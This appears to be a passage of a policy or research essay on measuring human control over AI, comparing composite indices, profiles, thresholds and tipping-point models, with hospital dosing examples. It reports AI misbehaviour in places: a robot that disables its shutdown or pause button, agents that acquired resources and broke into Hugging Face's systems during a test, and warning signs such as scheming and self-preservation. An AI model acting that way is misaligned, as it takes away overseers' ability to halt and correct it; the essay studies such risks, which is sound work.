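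| Society | Speed | Reversibility | Breadth | Contestability | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | **0.70** | 0.52 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | **0.6** |
| C | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.675 | **0.61** | 0.3 |

None of the three societies dominates another, and each rule ranks a different one first. The rankings differ because the rules are based on different assumptions about *substitution*, or how far a good score on one measure can make up for a bad score on another.

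The average treats the measures as perfect substitutes. A gain of 0.1 in speed makes up for a loss of 0.1 in contestability, even if that loss leaves people unable to contest anything.

The geometric mean responds to proportional changes instead. Doubling one score makes up for halving another, and a zero on any measure makes the combined score zero. In A, where speed is nine times contestability, a small gain in contestability raises the combined score about nine times as much as an equal gain in speed. Raising contestability from 0.1 to 0.2 would move A from last place to first, with a combined score of 0.62.

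If the combined score is the minimum of the measures, a high score on one can't make up for a low score on another. B's combined score would stay the same if its speed rose to 1.0, and C's would stay the same if its breadth fell from 0.5 to 0.3.

Weights can change the ranking too. If contestability counts for half of the average and the other measures share the rest equally, B comes first with 0.60, followed by C with 0.55 and A with 0.50.

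People who can't agree on exact weights may still agree on a range. Foster and colleagues propose keeping only the rankings that hold for every set of weights in such a range, and *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness* develops a similar test. Suppose everyone accepts that each of the four measures should have between 20% and 30% of the weight. A and C then always rank above B on a weighted average, but the order of A and C depends on the weights. This method ranks two of the three pairs, whereas dominance ranked none.

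Adding intervention cost as a fifth entry can change the top scorer again. If A, B and C score 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5 on it, with higher scores meaning lower costs, C has the highest average (0.64) and B the highest geometric mean (0.60). A society could also raise this score by using worse AI, since it loses less by halting a less useful system.

### Turning hours into scores

Someone has to convert hours and pounds into scores before combining them. Suppose the speed score falls in a straight line from 1 for an instant response to 0 for a response that takes 24 hours. B's speed score of 0.6 then means a response time of 9.6 hours. If the zero point were a week instead of a day, the same 9.6 hours would score 0.94. B's average would rise to 0.69 and overtake C's, although neither society had become faster.

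Van Puyenbroeck and Rogge (2019), in *Geometric Mean Quantity Indices with Benefit-of-the-Doubt Weights*, describe the geometric mean as more robust to rescaling. Multiplying every score on one measure by the same number can't change the ranking the geometric mean produces. But moving the zero point changes unequal scores by different proportions, and in this example B would overtake C on the geometric mean as well.

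Combining measures is harder when some have meaningful differences between their values and others only rank cases. In *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, Hedden and Nebel discuss a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya, which shows that seemingly plausible requirements for combining different types of scale contradict one another. *Multidimensional welfare aggregation* reaches a related result: if we can't compare the dimensions of welfare sufficiently, then under conditions like those in Kenneth Arrow's work on voting, a single dimension dominates the overall ranking. These results don't rule out every way of combining measures of control, but anyone who combines them has to defend the comparisons between them.

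### Lessons from the Human Development Index

Since 1990, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has combined life expectancy, education and income into one number, the Human Development Index. It used the arithmetic mean of the three until 2010, when it switched to the geometric mean. UNDP's *Human Development Index Frequently Asked Questions* (2015) explains that the switch was meant to make it harder to offset a low achievement in one dimension with a high achievement in another. The three have equal weight, on the assumption that all human beings value them equally. UNDP's *Technical Notes* (2025) still use the geometric mean.

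Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated that the new formula made an extra year of life expectancy worth $0.51 of annual income per person in Zimbabwe and about $9,000 in the richest countries. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's average income by 52 cents a year and shortened lives by a year would have raised the country's score.

The index's makers replied in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*, a post on the website of DRI, a research institute at New York University. They argued that such differences follow automatically when the dimensions are imperfect substitutes, and that the index measures capabilities, not welfare. Ravallion answers that any index places a value on one thing relative to another, whether or not anyone intends to maximise the index.

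Similar trade-offs can arise with control. Suppose a society scores 0.5 on speed, reversibility and breadth but only 0.01 on contestability, because people can contest one decision in a hundred. Letting them contest two in a hundred would raise the geometric mean of the scores about four times as much as raising reversibility from 0.5 to 0.6, a trade-off few people would choose deliberately.

A formula with better trade-offs may have other faults. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* finds that Ravallion's proposed alternative to the Human Development Index has more sensible trade-offs but produces less sensible rankings.

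Ravallion (2011), in *Mashup Indices of Development*, criticises indices whose makers can choose the components and weights almost freely. He contrasts these "mashup indices" with gross domestic product, for which market prices supply defensible weights. He found that Finland, first in *Newsweek*'s 2010 ranking of the world's best countries, would fall to 17th if health received all the weight. An index of control over AI would currently be a mashup index, because there is no market price for response time and no established theory of how to weight breadth.

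### When the measures affect one another

Adding up scores assumes that an improvement in one measure is worth the same whatever the others are, which can be wrong for breadth and speed. Suppose five regulators would take 1, 2, 4, 8 and 24 hours to decide on a halt. The decision takes one hour if any one of them can act alone, four hours if three must agree, and 24 hours if all five must agree. A fault that doubles every six hours would grow by about 12% in one hour and to 16 times its original size in 24 hours.

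A sixth regulator can speed up the decision under the first rule but can only delay it under the last. The number of bodies involved in halting a system therefore can't have a fixed positive or negative weight in a combined score.

A model of a specific fault can take some of these effects into account. Suppose Society D halts a system in two hours and needs £10 million to reverse the deployment, while Society E takes 48 hours and needs £1 million. Each society's loss is the harm done before the halt plus the reversal cost:

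| Harm per hour | Loss in Society D | Loss in Society E |
|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | £10.02 million | £1.48 million |
| £1 million | £12 million | £49 million |

E does better when the fault causes less than about £196,000 of harm an hour, and D does better above that. The weights here come from the fault instead of from someone's opinion, which is close to Ravallion's suggestion to set an index's weights using models of the outcomes people care about. But no fixed set of weights suits both faults, and deaths would still have to be counted separately.

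### The gap between capability and control

The same institutions may have less control once AI becomes more capable. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, express this as a *capability–control gap*:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI(t) stands for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time *t*. C_control(t) stands for the combined capacity of developers, governments, other institutions and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt those systems. C_control(t) covers only prevention, and Sienicki and Sienicki treat recovery after a catastrophe separately.

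They acknowledge that neither quantity has an agreed single-number measure, and they use the formula as conceptual shorthand. Suppose an index of capability rises from 50 to 60 while an index of control rises from 40 to 45. The gap widens from 10 to 15. If someone doubles every value on the control index, it rises from 80 to 90 and the gap stays at −30. Putting both indices on a scale from 0 to 1 wouldn't solve this, because a point of capability would still have no established relation to a point of control.

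Even with comparable units, a trend in the gap would not show whether control is adequate, because the margin may still be comfortable as the gap widens and an unsafe arrangement can remain unsafe as it narrows.

Their concept of *control lag* is easier to measure because it compares two lengths of time. A lag exists when the typical time between consequential changes to deployed AI systems is shorter than the time people need to assess a change and respond adequately. This resembles the comparison between time to build and time to check, but it covers changes to systems already in use and includes the time needed to respond.

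People can measure a control lag without deciding how many units of control equal one unit of capability. However, a lag doesn't prove that the safeguards are failing, because existing restrictions may already cover the changes, or developers may postpone the changes until an adequate response is ready.

### A metric of human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025) define a single number for long-term human power in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. They intend it as an objective for AI systems, which would act to preserve and increase people's power. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), they revise the metric and derive much of it from explicit axioms.

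The calculation starts with the goals a person might have, each of which is a set of possible states of the world. For each goal *g*, C_g is the probability that the person will achieve it, discounted for delay. The person's individual power, in bits, is

I = log₂ Σ C_g^ζ

where the sum covers all the goals and ζ is greater than 1, with 2 as the suggested value. A patient who can choose with certainty between two treatments has log₂(1² + 1²) = 1 bit of power. If she could aim for any of four treatments but had only a 50% chance of getting the one she chose, she would have log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits. The metric therefore favours a few reliable options over many unreliable ones.

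The next step combines everyone's individual power:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum covers all the people and ξ controls how strongly the metric penalises inequality. With ξ = 1, two people with 3 bits each have an aggregate power of 2. If one has 6 bits and the other none, the aggregate is about −0.02, although the total number of bits is the same.

This choice of ξ partly protects a person's last binary choice. If someone loses their only bit, no gain for one other person who starts with 1 bit can make up for the loss, but large enough gains for two such people can. Heitzig and Potham's formula protects the choice against gains by up to 2^ξ − 1 others, so protecting it against gains by eight billion people would require a ξ of about 33. A user who saw only the final number would not know which of these different moral positions it reflected.

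The final step combines aggregate power over time and across possible futures:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γ^k × 2^(−ηP_k))^ρ]

P_k is aggregate power *k* steps from now, and E is the expected value over possible futures. The factor γ gives less weight to later steps, η penalises unevenness over time, and ρ penalises uncertainty.

Heitzig and Potham designed the metric so that an AI system would need information only about what people might want and how they tend to behave, not about what they actually want. The metric also allows for human error. If an AI system could choose how many options to offer, it would offer roughly (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β describes how reliably the person picks the best one. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is about 19. This partly answers Croy's objection that maximising the number of options makes no sense, but someone still has to decide which goals to include.

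In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham tested the first version of the metric in a small simulated grid, where a locked door separated a simulated human from a target square. The AI system did not know which square the human wanted to reach and treated every open square as a possible target. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. So an AI system can learn helpful behaviour from such a metric in a very simple world. Because the grid had only one human, the experiment couldn't test how the metric divides power between people. Nobody has yet calculated the metric for a hospital or a country.

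A high score might also hide a loss of control over the AI itself. Heitzig and Potham's analysis suggests that their robot would usually let people pause it but would often disable a button that destroyed it, because people would permanently lose its help. If it judged its help important enough, it might disable the pause button too. That would increase people's power as the metric measures it, while reducing their ability to halt the system.

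The metric also adds up what individuals can achieve, whereas many goals, such as restoring the ozone layer, require a group. Heitzig and Potham mention that one could calculate a group's power to achieve collective goals, but they don't develop this version.

### When the number has consequences

Heitzig and Potham propose that AI systems maximise their metric only "softly", sometimes choosing actions with lower scores. They expect the metric to miss some important aspects of power, which a system pursuing the highest possible score might damage.

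Governments and companies also have reasons to pursue a score at the expense of what it measures. Ravallion describes a cabinet minister whose president told him to quickly improve the country's position in the World Bank's Doing Business ranking. The minister identified the key indicators and raised the ranking markedly with a few simple legal changes. He admitted the changes were unlikely to have much effect on the country's development.

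A minister under pressure to raise a control score could give ten more agencies the legal authority to halt AI systems without giving them the technical means, which would increase only the measured breadth. A supplier could increase the share of its decisions that can be contested by recording thousands of trivial ones that anyone can appeal. It could also shorten its official response time by treating early warnings as routine maintenance, so that timing starts later.

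The choice of formula affects how even an honest government would spend money on improvement. Suppose £1 million would raise Society A's speed by 0.05 or its contestability by 0.02. The average would rise more if the money went to speed (by 0.0125, compared with 0.005 for contestability), but the geometric mean would rise more if it went to contestability (by about 0.024, compared with 0.007 for speed). A government judged by its average would therefore keep making its fast response faster while people still couldn't contest nine decisions in ten.

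If the combined number is the lowest score, and contestability scores lowest, the government has a reason to spend on contestability. But it also has an incentive to cut spending on everything else, because the other scores can fall almost as low without changing the combined number.

### Reporting a profile

A *profile* reports each measure separately, in its own units. Ravallion calls this the "dashboard" alternative to a composite index. For a hospital group's dosing system, it might look like this:

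| Measure | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Response time in an unannounced drill | 9 hours | 6 hours |
| Reversal cost | £10 million | £14 million |
| Residual loss | None expected | None expected |
| Cost of halting the system for a day | £200,000 | £200,000 |
| Independent bodies able to halt it within a day | 2 | 4 |
| Share of dosing decisions that patients can contest | 20% | 11% |

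The hospital group now responds faster and is easier for others to stop, but it depends more on the system, and its patients have lost nearly half of their ability to contest decisions. An average of these measures could easily show no change, so nobody would have a reason to investigate. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly recommend separate requirements for different kinds of failure, because an overall score can hide inadequate protection in one critical area behind improvements elsewhere.

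A profile also lets people with different priorities use the same data. A patients' group may care most about contestability, and a cybersecurity agency about response time. Neither has to accept weights chosen by the other or by an index's designer.

The main argument for a single number is that it gets attention. Ravallion accepts that the Human Development Index has made many people more aware of aspects of welfare that income doesn't capture well, and a table of six measures for every AI system in a country would get less press coverage. One compromise is to publish the profile with a tool that lets readers choose their own weights, as the OECD does with its Better Life Index. Readers could then see whether a ranking holds under reasonable changes in the weights.

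Suppliers can manipulate profiles too, for example by misreporting a response time. But because a profile lists each measure separately, a false improvement in response time can't hide a fall in contestability.

People can also use a profile to detect a gradual loss of control without agreeing on how much each measure matters. They could conclude that they were losing control if, over several years, response times lengthened, reversal costs rose and no measure improved.

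## Whether a continuous measure can replace a pass or fail threshold

A health ministry can see from a profile that its control over AI is falling, but it still has to decide when to act. It could set a threshold in advance. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from public sources, says that early writing on AI safety treated loss of control itself as a threshold event, in which a sufficiently capable system either stayed under human control or didn't. Later work added slower forms, in which people come to depend on AI and gradually lose their part in collective decisions. If control can decline this slowly, it may seem better to track it continuously than to set a threshold.

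### The case for replacing the threshold

The argument for a continuous measure is that control varies by degree, any pass or fail threshold is arbitrary, a threshold hides decline until control falls below it, and it gives no credit for improvement.

Control varies by degree. For example, one hospital may need an hour to halt its dosing system, while another needs a week. But a quantity can vary continuously while its effects change abruptly, as when cooling water freezes at a particular temperature. If control behaves like this, there is a real threshold between pass and fail.

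The objection that a threshold is arbitrary is most convincing close to the line. It's hard to explain why a hospital should pass if it takes 24 hours to halt a system but fail if it takes ten minutes longer. However, there can be good reasons for putting the line roughly where it is. Suppose an intrusion doubles in size every six hours, and the ministry's specialists can cope with one that has grown to 20 times its initial size. They have to stop it within about 26 hours. A limit of 24 or 25 hours would be reasonable, but a limit of 60 hours would not, because by then the intrusion would be about 1,000 times its initial size.

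A continuous measure can miss the danger it is meant to track, just as a precise threshold can. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews about red lines, which are thresholds that trigger a strong response from developers or governments. Participants disagreed about whether red lines would work for AI systems that do AI research. One pointed out that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the abstract risk behind it. For example, "autonomous self-improvement" describes the worry but is hard to measure, and an easily measured test score used in its place may miss the worry.

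A pass or fail threshold can hide decline. Under a 24-hour limit, for example, a system still passes if its halt time rises from one hour to 23. But whoever applies the limit has to measure the halt time, and can publish it along with the result.

A pass or fail threshold can ignore a large improvement and reward a small one. Suppose a fault costs £1 million for every hour until the AI system is halted, and the test requires a halt within 24 hours. A hospital group that cuts its halt time from 100 hours to 30 saves £70 million per fault and still fails. Another group that cuts its time from 25 hours to 23 saves £2 million and passes. A regulator that rewarded only passes would encourage the less useful improvement. Sometimes, though, a faster halt has no benefit if it still comes too late. If an AI agent needs ten hours to copy a secret file, halting it after 30 hours doesn't prevent the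 copying any more than halting it after 100.

### The case for keeping a threshold

Defenders of thresholds point out that many decisions are yes or no. A ministry can approve a system for one ward or attach conditions, but it eventually has to allow or refuse each particular use.

The threshold for a yes-or-no decision can vary from case to case, however. Suppose a dosing system would bring £20 million of benefits a year, and the ministry expects one fault a year, costing £1 million for every hour until someone halts the system. Approval makes sense if hospitals can halt it within 20 hours. If the benefits were £40 million, the limit would be 40 hours. If they were still £20 million but a fault cost £5 million an hour, the limit would be four hours. A fixed limit of 24 hours would be too lenient in the first and third cases and too strict in the second.

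The drawback of this flexibility is that the same calculation permits slower and slower halts as AI becomes more useful. Suppose an upgrade each year adds 10% to the halt time and brings benefits that exceed the extra expected harm. After 25 upgrades, halting the system takes nearly 11 times as long, and the ministry has approved every upgrade without considering the total increase. It could avoid this by comparing each upgrade with the original system instead of last year's version, but it would still need a threshold for how large a total increase to accept.

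Permanent losses of control are different because people can't correct a bad trade-off afterwards. The value of keeping options open is a reason to wait, but a large enough benefit can outweigh it. Anyone who thinks no benefit could justify a 1% chance of permanently losing control therefore needs a fixed limit, though that limit still applies to a continuous quantity, the probability of loss. The limit has to be above zero, because a society that accepted no chance of permanent loss could hardly deploy anything.

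Thresholds also help other people tell whether a developer has kept its promises. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes *if-then commitments*, in which a developer decides on its response before it knows the test results. For example, a developer might commit to strengthen security, restrict deployment and monitor use in real time if a model can meaningfully help novices create and use biological weapons. A developer that had promised only to "maintain adequate control" could decide what was adequate after finishing a profitable model. A former researcher at a leading AI company, interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

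Many published thresholds are too vague to work this way. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI developers signed safety commitments, and companies have since published frameworks with thresholds for action. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the definitions of these thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored an earlier Anthropic policy at 25% on defining its thresholds quantitatively. One of the policy's thresholds, for a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, was fairly precise, but the policy didn't specify how Anthropic would measure it.

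Thresholds of this kind also cover only a model's capabilities and leave out what people can do about it. A dosing model could stay below every capability threshold while hospitals lost the ability to work without it.

### The dispute over measuring democracy

Political scientists have similarly debated whether democracy comes in degrees. *Democracy and Dichotomies* (Collier and Adcock, 1999) reviews both sides. Kenneth Bollen and Robert Jackman argued in 1989 that democracy is "always a matter of degree" and that sorting countries into two classes is a mistake. They considered it meaningless to claim that democracy began in a country on a single date.

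In *Classifying Political Regimes*, Alvarez, Cheibub and colleagues (1996) defended sorting countries into two classes, democratic and not democratic. To count as democratic, a country had to fill its chief executive office and its legislature through contested elections. They accepted that some democracies are more democratic than others, but argued that democracy has a "natural zero point" because a country without contested elections is not democratic at all. They classified 141 countries for each year from 1950, or from independence, to 1990, and counted 1,740 of the 4,730 country-years as democratic.

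Bollen and Jackman thought borderline cases supported measuring democracy by degrees. Alvarez and colleagues replied that a case looks borderline only when the rules are bad or information is missing. Their example was Botswana, which held multiparty elections with little repression, but where the same party had won every time, so nobody knew whether it would give up power if it lost. They had to choose which mistake to risk, and they classified Botswana as a dictatorship.

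An AI system that nobody has ever tried to halt is in a similar position. The ministry may have legal authority and a switch, but it doesn't know whether they work. Giving it a score of 0.5 would confuse uncertainty about control with moderate control. A drill would supply some of the missing information. Until someone holds one, the ministry has to choose which mistake to risk, and if the system could do irreversible harm, it is safer to assume that the halt would fail.

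Alvarez and colleagues also argued that fine scales are not necessarily more accurate, because they produce smaller errors but more of them. If a drill can be wrong by up to an hour, it may give a slightly wrong halt time for almost every hospital. A pass or fail test with a 24-hour limit can misclassify only hospitals whose true time is between 23 and 25 hours. Few hospitals fall in that range if most take either two hours or a week, but many may if most take about a day.

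Elkins (2000), in *Gradations of Democracy?*, later tested competing measures of democracy and found that graded ones were generally more valid and reliable. Collier and Adcock report his finding that a graded measure revealed effects of democracy on whether countries start wars, which a simple division into democracies and non-democracies would have hidden. In studies of political stability, one cut-off could hide a relationship that another revealed.

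Collier and Adcock recommend choosing a two-class or graded measure of democracy according to its purpose, rather than by arguing about the nature of democracy. Someone studying the transition to democracy as an event needs to know when it starts and ends. Two classes may also be enough if nearly all countries are clearly democratic or clearly not. But researchers need a graded measure to check this, and the answer can change. One count that Collier and Adcock cite found that the proportion of intermediate regimes doubled between 1990 and 1997. They also support using several thresholds and reporting how the choice of threshold affects the results.

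A ministry can use a threshold to decide whether to approve a dosing system, while a researcher can use the full range of the same data to look for early signs of decline.

Collier and Adcock add that some tests should be pass or fail because the absence of one feature can cancel the meaning of the others. Free elections mean little if the army keeps the real power. They express this as (X₁ + X₂ + X₃) × X₄, which is zero whenever X₄ is zero. Detection may be such a feature in control over AI. If nobody can notice a fault, a fast switch and five regulators with the authority to use it don't help. Contestability is different, because a hospital with a poor appeals process can still benefit from a fast halt.

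### How a continuous quantity can contain a threshold

A simple model shows how a real threshold can exist in something that varies smoothly. Suppose *x* is a society's control over AI, from 0 to 1, and it changes over time *t*, in years, according to

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(x − 0.4)

The left side is the rate at which control changes. Between 0 and 1, both *x* and 1 − *x* are positive, so the direction of change depends on the sign of *x* − 0.4. Control grows towards 1 when *x* is above 0.4 and shrinks towards 0 when it is below. At exactly 0.4 control stays the same, but the slightest disturbance sends it towards 1 or 0.

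Control could behave like this if it helps sustain itself. Nurses who can set doses by hand train other nurses, and regulators who understand AI systems can argue for the staff they need. Once too few of these people remain, the skills disappear faster than anyone can replace them. The figure of 0.4 is only an illustration.

Two societies that start just 0.1 apart have very different futures:

| Control at the start | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
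|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

The threshold at 0.4 separates a society that recovers from one that collapses, so it is much less arbitrary than a 24-hour limit chosen for convenience. But control changes by only about 0.01 in the first year, so an observer might think both societies were stable.

The tipping point can also move. Suppose growing dependence on AI removes another 0.03 of control each year, so that dx/dt = x(1 − x)(x − 0.4) − 0.03. The tipping point rises to about 0.52, and control now collapses in the society that starts at 0.45 as well. If the added loss exceeds about 0.066 a year, control collapses from any starting level. A legal minimum of 0.4 would therefore become too low as the loss increased.

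Deliberate effort lowers the tipping point. If a society adds 0.02 of control each year, by training nurses for example, the tipping point falls to about 0.31 and a society at 0.35 recovers. Adding more than about 0.033 a year would let it recover from any level. Crossing the tipping point therefore becomes permanent only when people can no longer make a large enough effort to recover.

### Points of no return

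Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, describes such a *point of no return* as the day when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He expects it to be an extended period instead of a single day, and thinks it could come years before AI noticeably speeds up economic growth. An AI system might persuade powerful people to ignore warnings about it long before there are enough robots and factories to transform the economy.

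As a precedent, Kokotajlo points out that European powers dominated the world's oceans and ruled most of the Americas by 1700, but world economic growth did not really pick up until about 1850. He warns against relying heavily on such analogies and accepts that the point of no return could also come after growth accelerates. In a later review of the essay, he stood by its argument.

If he is right, an economic growth threshold could be useless as a warning, however carefully chosen. In the tipping model, even a direct measure of control would be easy to misread because control changes very slowly near the tipping point.

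Other writers expect people to lose control through many small changes. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, reviews several such scenarios. In one, human autonomy declines until society reaches a tipping point. In another, lesser harms from AI accumulate until society collapses irreversibly. He objects that the two scenarios he examines most closely include only feedback that worsens the decline, and leave out conflict and organised resistance. English textile workers resisted by smashing machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. He expects a society's path to branch, reverse or change suddenly.

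In the model, resistance pushes control upward, and this push may grow as people notice what they are losing. If it exceeds 0.033 a year whenever control is low, there is no point of no return. But Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and Kokotajlo's scenarios include AI systems that neutralise their opponents early. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether people would keep the ability to resist as they lost control in other ways.

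Jedlička's argument also makes continuous tracking less reassuring. If conflict over AI can cause sudden changes, a ministry that measures control once a year may not notice one until it is too late.

### Evidence that could locate a tipping point

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) lists finding the tipping points of human influence as a research priority for preventing gradual disempowerment. It suggests that researchers who study the same systems over time might detect the loss of influence before its worst effects occur.

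Comparing similar organisations would help show whether there is a real threshold. Suppose a month-long outage forces 60 hospitals to set doses by hand. Of the 30 where at least 40% of nurses have kept the skill, 27 rebuild a full manual service within a year. Of the other 30, only four do. If the success rate jumps at around 40%, there may be a tipping point. If it rises steadily with the share of nurses who have kept the skill, there is probably no sharp line. Researchers would also have to rule out other causes, such as differences in the hospitals' budgets.

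Slower recovery can also be a sign that control is close to collapse. In the model, a society with full control and no outside pressure recovers half of a small loss in about 1.2 years. If pressure from AI rises to 0.06 a year, just below the 0.066 that would cause a collapse, control settles at about 0.83. That level may still look healthy, but recovering half of a small loss now takes about 4.5 years. A hospital could look for this slowdown by repeating the same drill every year and recording how long its staff take to return to normal performance. But slower recovery could have an ordinary cause, such as a staff shortage, and a sudden shock could push a society past its tipping point without any slowdown beforehand.

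Researchers can study tipping points in hospitals, companies and perhaps countries, but they can't observe several civilisations losing control of AI and compare which ones recover. Any threshold for humanity as a whole will therefore have to allow for a wide range of possible tipping points.

### Schemes that grade the loss of control

Several proposals replace a single threshold with grades. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) uses three. *Deviation* causes limited harm and is easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control causes great harm and is difficult but possible to contain. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

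A review of 130 works found 40 scenarios of losing control, 12 of which were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. The review placed each of the 12 on two axes, *severity* (how many people the event affects and how badly) and *persistence* (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Of the 12, eight were bounded and four were strict.

The line between deviation and bounded loss is about $1.4 billion of damage, which is the $1 billion threshold the US government used in 2011 to identify cyberattacks of national importance, adjusted for inflation. The upper line is existential catastrophe. Stix and colleagues found no figure for it in the literature, so they placed it on the graph for illustration. They stress that none of the boundaries is exact.

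Their scale runs from 0, for $1 of damage, to 100, for $550 trillion:

score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The $1.4 billion line has a score of 62. Each doubling of the damage adds about two points, whether from $1.4 billion to $2.8 billion or from $275 trillion to $550 trillion. One graph can therefore show disasters of very different sizes, but equal distances on it don't represent equal amounts of harm.

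The larger problem is that Stix and colleagues used the same economic estimate for both severity and persistence. They considered it close enough for their 12 scenarios, but accepted that the two can differ. Suppose one AI system causes a power cut that costs $2 billion and ends within a day, while another costs the public $10 million a year but nobody can shut it down. Judged by economic damage, the power cut counts as a bounded loss of control and the second system only as a deviation, although people have less control over the second system. A measure of control would need a separate unit for persistence, such as the time it takes to halt the system.

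A scale based on damage is also slow to register loss of control, which Stix and colleagues call a "creeping problem" because a society may be on course for disaster before any harm appears. They leave gradual human disempowerment out of their taxonomy because it is so uncertain.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, tries to provide earlier warnings. IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists seven kinds of behaviour to watch for: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of unintended goals, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. It then defines warning levels by where and how often these appear:

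| Level | What people observe |
|---|---|
| 0 | No warning signs |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings of the same sign |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment, or measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, and harm on a large scale |

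IST wants technical staff and executives to agree on their responses before AI systems cross critical thresholds, but the thresholds are open to interpretation. In IST's *Q&A* (2026), one of the report's authors says the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation, which the written definition of Level 4 doesn't mention. A dosing fault that injures patients in many hospitals could count as Level 4 because it does measurable harm, or as Level 3 because the supplier can correct it within an hour.

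The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is also hard to classify. It began in a controlled test, which suggests Level 1, and OpenAI's staff could still shut the agents down, which suggests Level 3. But the agents had acquired resources without permission and broken into another company's systems, which suggests Level 4. If each level triggered a different response, officials could lose time arguing about which one applied.

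The levels also depend on how hard people look for incidents. A company that improves its monitoring may move from Level 1 to Level 3 because it finds incidents it used to miss, even as its control improves.

Moon and Boudreaux instead propose thresholds for human presence. For high-stakes areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure, they recommend that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions. The minimum would depend on what each area requires for legitimacy and reversibility. For example, a health ministry might insist that doctors can order a halt without any AI system's agreement, but let AI systems arrange appointments by themselves.

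Such a minimum can reveal a loss of control before any damage occurs, but doctors who nearly always follow an AI system's advice could still meet it. The ministry would therefore also have to check how independently they judge.

### Tracking, floors and agreed triggers

A mixed design keeps the continuous measures and adds lines where people need them. It sets a *floor* on each measure, which is a minimum level that a high score on another measure can't make up for. For response times and costs, the floor is the worst acceptable value. A warning line above each floor gives people time to act. For the hospital group's dosing system, the design might look like this:

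| Measure | This year | Warning line | Floor | Agreed action at the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | 6 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours | Stop new installations until a drill succeeds |
| Reversal cost | £14 million | £16 million | £20 million | Restart manual training in every hospital |
| Residual loss | None expected | Any lasting injury expected | Any death expected | Suspend the use that creates the risk |
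| Cost of halting for a day | £200,000 | £500,000 | £1 million | Pay for backup staff |
| Independent bodies able to halt it within a day | 4 | 3 | 2 | Stop new installations until another body can halt it |
| Contestable share of decisions | 11% | 15% | 10% | Have a nurse review every disputed dose |

The group is above every floor, so a pass or fail test would show no problem. But its contestable share fell from 20% to 11% in a year and is now below its warning line. This gives the group a reason to act before the share reaches its floor, whatever the group's scores on the other measures.

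Where there may be a tipping point, the trigger for action has to be well above it:

trigger = danger point + (yearly decline × years needed to act) + margin for measurement error

Suppose the danger point is 0.40, control is falling by 0.03 a year, action takes two years, and the measurement could be wrong by 0.05. The trigger for action should then be 0.40 + 2 × 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.51. If the decline speeds up to 0.06 a year, the trigger rises to 0.57. If researchers think the danger point could be as high as 0.50, a cautious ministry would add another 0.10. Setting the trigger therefore requires continuous tracking, because the margin depends on how fast control is falling.

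Several floors produce more false alarms than one. If each of six measures has an independent 5% chance a year of wrongly appearing to breach its floor, the chance of at least one false alarm that year is about 26%. The group could repeat a measurement before taking expensive action, provided it sets a deadline for doing so, as OpenAI does for serious security alerts.

Hospitals can also treat the floor as a target. One that takes two hours to halt the system might let this rise to 23, since it would still pass. The ministry could discourage this by publishing the actual times and charging lower fees to hospitals that respond faster. Hospitals below the floor would also get credit for improving, but they still could not ignore the agreed action.

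People may also move a floor when they are about to cross it. They need to be able to revise floors, because early estimates may be wrong and tipping points can shift. One solution is to let the ministry tighten a floor immediately, but relax it only after an independent review and a year's delay. The supplier then can't get a floor lowered by arguing that this year's upgrade is too valuable to miss.

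An agreed action can still fail, as OpenAI's automatic stop did in September 2026. The hospital group should therefore rehearse the action for each floor while it is still well above that floor. If it can't find enough teachers to restart manual training, it has to raise the floor that triggers the training or choose another action.
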